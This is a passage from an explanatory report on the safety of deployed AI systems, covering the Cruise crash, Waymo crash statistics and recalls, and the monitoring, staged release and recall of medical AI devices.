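| 5.8 s | Wheel slip put the car into a mode in which it gradually stops |
| 8.8 s | The car stopped for good |

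The car dragged the woman about six metres, and she survived with severe injuries. It might have dragged her up to 30 metres without the wheel slip, which the software never identified as a sign of a trapped person.

The design included the right response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car could either pull over or stay where it was, depending on where the impact occurred, who was involved and how serious it seemed. But the software had to judge these factors with the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. This was a common-cause failure, because one perception error caused both the driving and the response to the collision to fail.

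Carrier Management (2024) reports that engineering consultants found two errors besides the misjudged impact. The car failed to detect the woman's location, although one of its cameras captured her feet and lower legs the whole time. It also got its own position wrong. It was already in the lane beside the kerb, so pulling over had little benefit.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves after a collision. In San Francisco, the car moved again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. A brief wait would have been enough, because the remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened.

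Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that this encouraged its engineers to get cars out of the way quickly. Blocking a lane on a slow city street for a minute is far less harmful than moving a car with someone underneath, but staying put on a fast road or a railway crossing could be deadly. The choice of safe state should therefore depend on the location, and the car should assume that anyone it has lost track of may still be nearby.

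A person in the car would probably have prevented the dragging, and Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. Preventing the dragging would have been easier than preventing the Tempe crash, where the operator had to stay alert through a long, uneventful drive. In San Francisco, the impact would have alerted even a distracted operator, who would then only have had to keep the car still.

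Cruise's car could also have avoided the first impact or reduced its force. The woman entered the car's lane 6.6 metres ahead, when it was travelling at 18 mph. The investigators found that braking immediately would have avoided her, but the software took about half a second to send the command. Earlier, the car had accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond when she came back.

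The investigators found no hardware or software fault, which again shows that an alarm for broken parts does little when the system misreads a scene. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even a long road test could miss a failure that rare, so developers have to look for it by simulating collisions and their aftermath.

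### Rules for driverless cars

Under the Standing General Order, American companies must report driverless crashes to the federal government. The order covers every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag opens, as well as many minor ones. The reports can be used to compare driverless fleets with human drivers, but they reveal a failure only after it has caused harm.

Requirements for safeguards have been weaker. Safety assessments were voluntary in 2019, when the NTSB recommended requiring companies to submit one before testing on public roads. Arizona required companies testing a car with nobody inside to declare that the car could reach a safe state, but had no process for checking this. The Cruise crash shows why a declaration is not enough, because the car reached what its designers considered a safe state while a woman was underneath it.

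In March 2026, the Senate inquiry found that companies were deciding for themselves how much delay in remote assistance was dangerous. Senator Markey's office announced a bill that would set standards for this delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report more about their work. A limit on delay would be useful if it applied to the slowest connections as well as the median. It should also cover the wait for an available assistant, which can be much longer than the transmission delay.

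### How often driverless cars crash

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which compares its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with human driving in the same cities. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
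|---|---|---|---|
| All types | About 180 | About 1,020 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The totals include crashes that were someone else's fault. Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Waymo's count does not separate out the rear-end crashes in which its car was in front, so it is unclear from this count whether abrupt braking is part of the reason for the higher share.

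The 82% reduction partly reflects Waymo's decision to raise the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. Crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, without any adjustment.

Another objection is that the human drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or in old cars, and a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cannot compare its cars with sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, which suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

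Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Its cities also have hardly any snow, and the comparison does not adjust for time of day. The results therefore support Waymo's system only within its operating limits. Even among its cities, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

Subject to those limits, the figures are strong evidence for prevention. A Waymo car has no driver to correct it, and a remote assistant is too slow to stop most collisions, so the low crash rate must come mainly from the car itself and the choice of where it drives. The data cannot show whether the car's software misreads few scenes or other onboard systems catch many of its errors, because both would reduce crashes.

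Deaths involving driverless cars are still too rare to compare their fatality rate with that of human drivers. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many deaths, but Waymo ran the test itself, and simulations of past human crashes cannot reveal the kinds of crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

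A low injury rate does not rule out such a failure. A flaw that killed one person every 100 million miles would raise Waymo's rate of injury crashes only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, which nobody would notice. But that flaw alone would cause almost as many deaths per mile as human driving did in the United States in 2013. Even after 271 million miles, there would be about a 7% chance that it had not yet killed anyone.

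## Monitoring, staged release and recall after deployment

Developers may discover a flaw too rare to show up in testing only after it has hurt someone. Correcting every copy of the model can still protect others.

### How many people a hidden fault reaches

Suppose an update makes a scan reader miss a kind of tumour it used to find. One missed tumour proves little, because every reader misses some, so the developer recognizes the fault only after k misses have come to light. The fault causes r misses a day, and each takes L days to surface. By the time the developer recognizes the fault, the number of patients harmed is about:

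k + rL

Suppose a fault harms r patients a day, each miss takes L days to surface, and k misses are needed as evidence of the fault. The fault will have harmed k + rL patients by the time that evidence is complete. If k is 20, r is 4 and L is 90, the twentieth miss happens on day 5 but does not surface until day 95, by which time the fault has harmed 380 patients.

Better reporting reduces the total number of misses only slightly. If hospitals report only half the misses that surface, 40 have to occur before the developer has 20 reports, which raises the total from 380 to 400. Shortening the delay would make a much larger difference. If hospitals gave one in ten of the patients with a clear scan a different kind of test within ten days, about 200 misses would have to occur for these tests to find 20, and another 40 would occur during the ten days. The total would be 240, but the extra tests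 would be expensive.

Sharing reports also helps. Suppose ten hospitals each have a tenth of the misses. The fault harms 560 patients if each hospital waits until it has seen 20 misses of its own, but 380 if they pool their reports.

### When a staged release helps

In a staged release, the developer first gives the new version to a small share of users. If those users account for a tenth of the volume, r falls from 4 to 0.4.

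| Time for a failure to surface | People harmed at full volume | People harmed at a tenth of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 10 days | 60 | 24 |
| 90 days | 380 | 56 |

When failures come to light immediately, the staged release doesn't change the total. The same 20 failures have to happen first, but over 50 days instead of 5. A small first stage can still help if the developer needs time to switch the system off, or if one fault can affect every copy at once, as in the outage that stopped Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan.

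The first stage also has to last long enough for misses to surface. Suppose the developer releases the scan reader at a tenth of the volume for 30 days, sees no problem and then releases it everywhere. The model has made 12 misses by then, but none has surfaced. It makes the next eight in two days and runs at full volume for another 90 days before the twentieth surfaces. The total is 380 misses, the same as without a pilot. To keep the total at 56, the pilot would have to last 140 days, which is a long time to withhold a better model from the other nine tenths of patients.

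The early users should also resemble the later ones. A pilot in hospitals that all use the same make of scanner will not reveal a fault that appears only with another make.

### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls give some evidence of how long faults in medical AI go uncorrected. Under US rules, a recall can be a correction or a removal, so a software update may count as a recall.

Most AI devices reach American hospitals after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. This route, known as 510(k), does not necessarily require testing on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found that 56% had a reported clinical performance study and only 12 devices had a randomized trial.

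Two studies have examined whether devices with less evidence are more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) modelled the time to recall for the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues used.

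| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time to recall | 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after approval |
| Link with weak evidence | 2.8 times the odds of recall without clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the recall rate when information on a clinical study was missing (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

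Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, counting each recall separately when a device had several. Of these, 59% were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The share of recalls that came within a year of clearance was about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The age of the devices may explain part of that gap, since a recently cleared device can only have had an early recall.

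The link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible but uncertain. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without. The difference shrank after adjustment for other device features, partly because the model was designed to pull weak effects towards zero. The model's interval for missing study information includes both no effect and a recall rate more than three times as high. Neither study can show that more clinical testing would have prevented the recalls.

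Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. Another possible reason is that large companies sell to more hospitals, which gives a fault more chances to appear.

Many of these recalls were unrelated to a model's errors. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found that 46% of 162 recalls of AI devices had a software-related cause. In Ren and colleagues' study, manufacturers recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of software-only devices.

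Recalls probably undercount AI failures by a wide margin. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so companies may have fixed faults that do not appear in the data. Chen and colleagues note that recalls are usually voluntary, often start slowly and exclude what the FDA calls market withdrawals. A recall also counts as one event regardless of how many patients the fault affected.

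Reports of problems cover more devices than recalls do. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of reported problems and the safety notices published in 18 European countries, and found reports on 77 devices. Manufacturers had recalled only 21 of them. Some of the rest may have had minor problems, such as a labelling error. But the reports are incomplete too, because 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. About a third of the 77 devices appeared only in the European notices, so a hospital checking only the FDA's database would have missed them.

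Some failures never reach any database. If an AI and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may record a late diagnosis without connecting it to the software.

### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless cars are easier to monitor because they record their journeys and many of their mistakes are visible to other people. Waymo also owns its whole fleet, so it can update every car itself. Its recall over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses shows that these updates can be fast, but also that a failure can return after a fix.

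American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the federal vehicle safety regulator, explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed and then drove on too soon. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved on. The feature predated the update and had not caused this behaviour before. Knight Capital's old trading code similarly became dangerous after a change elsewhere in the software.

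| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo released the faulty update, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decided to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall |
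| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate |

The decision to fix the fault came 38 days after the first known case, and updating every car took another 18 days. The formal recall followed once the repair was complete. The fault caused no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first case, but outsiders also reported problems. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the investigation. In a letter that NHTSA published, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road.

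Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout did not finish until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Releasing a fix in stages limits the damage if the fix itself is faulty, but it leaves the known fault in the remaining cars for longer.

The January incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update had corrected one cause of the failure, but a human error could still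 produce the same result. A worksheet with a separate row for each cause might have revealed this remaining risk.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The failure therefore recurred, but the fix may still have made it less frequent. The faulty update had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards may have been much longer. Judging the fix would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after.

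### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had a similar problem in April and May 2026, when they repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

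*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the failure happened again in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's motor vehicle regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. As of late November it was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

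Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so people had a chance to act on close calls before anyone was hurt. But a company that can update its software in two weeks may still need months to repair it properly. Until then, restricting where the system operates is the more dependable measure. Waymo did this for flooded roads too, and NHTSA notes that it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while the final remedy was still in development.

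### What monitoring needs

Monitoring starts with data on what happened after each decision. A hospital needs to link the AI's result to the patient's later diagnosis, which may come from another hospital. For breast screening, these diagnoses include interval cancers. The hospital should also record which version of the model read the scan and what the radiologist decided, since otherwise nobody can tell whether an update caused a rise in misses.

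Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning. Windecker and colleagues point out that an AI's performance may change when the patient population shifts or a hospital replaces its scanners. A hospital can notice such a change within days, but the change does not prove that the model has become less accurate.

Someone has to decide in advance how many failures will trigger an investigation. Suppose a screening programme normally learns of four cancers a month that its AI missed, and that the misses are independent.

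| Investigate if the monthly count reaches | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of an alarm in a month when misses have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 69% |
| 9 | 2% | 41% |

At a threshold of nine, the programme would have about a 79% chance of detecting the doubling within three months of it appearing in the data. The lower threshold is probably better, because an unnecessary investigation takes some staff time while a missed fault could kill people. A single case should be enough to trigger an investigation when the failure is as obvious and dangerous as driving past a school bus while a child is crossing.

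An investigation protects people only if someone has the authority to restrict or withdraw the system. The company that runs it may be reluctant to do this, because it would lose revenue and may believe its fix has worked. In December 2025, Waymo rejected a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying its recent updates were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. The January incident in Austin happened about five weeks later. A hospital should therefore name a person who can switch off its AI without the vendor's agreement, and make sure staff can still do the work without it.

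If an update introduces a fault, restoring the previous version may be faster than writing a fix. This works only if the developer has kept the previous version and it does not have a worse fault.

Finally, the team has to check that the fix worked. The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of how long this takes. If Waymo's cars in Austin passed stopped buses 1.5 times a week before the fix, two weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of its old level would take 20 weeks without one. These figures would change if the fleet grew or shrank.

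Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and only weeks with school buses on the road count. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation.

### Legal duties for medical AI

American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries, and doctors may report problems voluntarily. Most recalls are voluntary, but Chen and colleagues note that the FDA can order one if a manufacturer fails to act on a device that endangers health.

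A substantial change to a medical device may need new clearance, which can delay a fix. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers get a plan for certain future changes approved in advance. If a correction falls within that plan, they can release it without a new application.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. When they take corrective action for safety reasons, they must also send users a field safety notice. Ren and colleagues collected these notices from regulators' websites country by country and recommend a unified surveillance system.

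The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI to collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its life. Hospitals that use such a system will have to monitor it and inform the provider if they find a risk. Like the Act's rule on risk management, these duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

Incident reports depend on someone suspecting the device, which is unlikely when a missed tumour looks like an ordinary human error. A hospital can partly make up for this by using its purchase contract to require the vendor to announce every version change and pass on faults that other hospitals have found.
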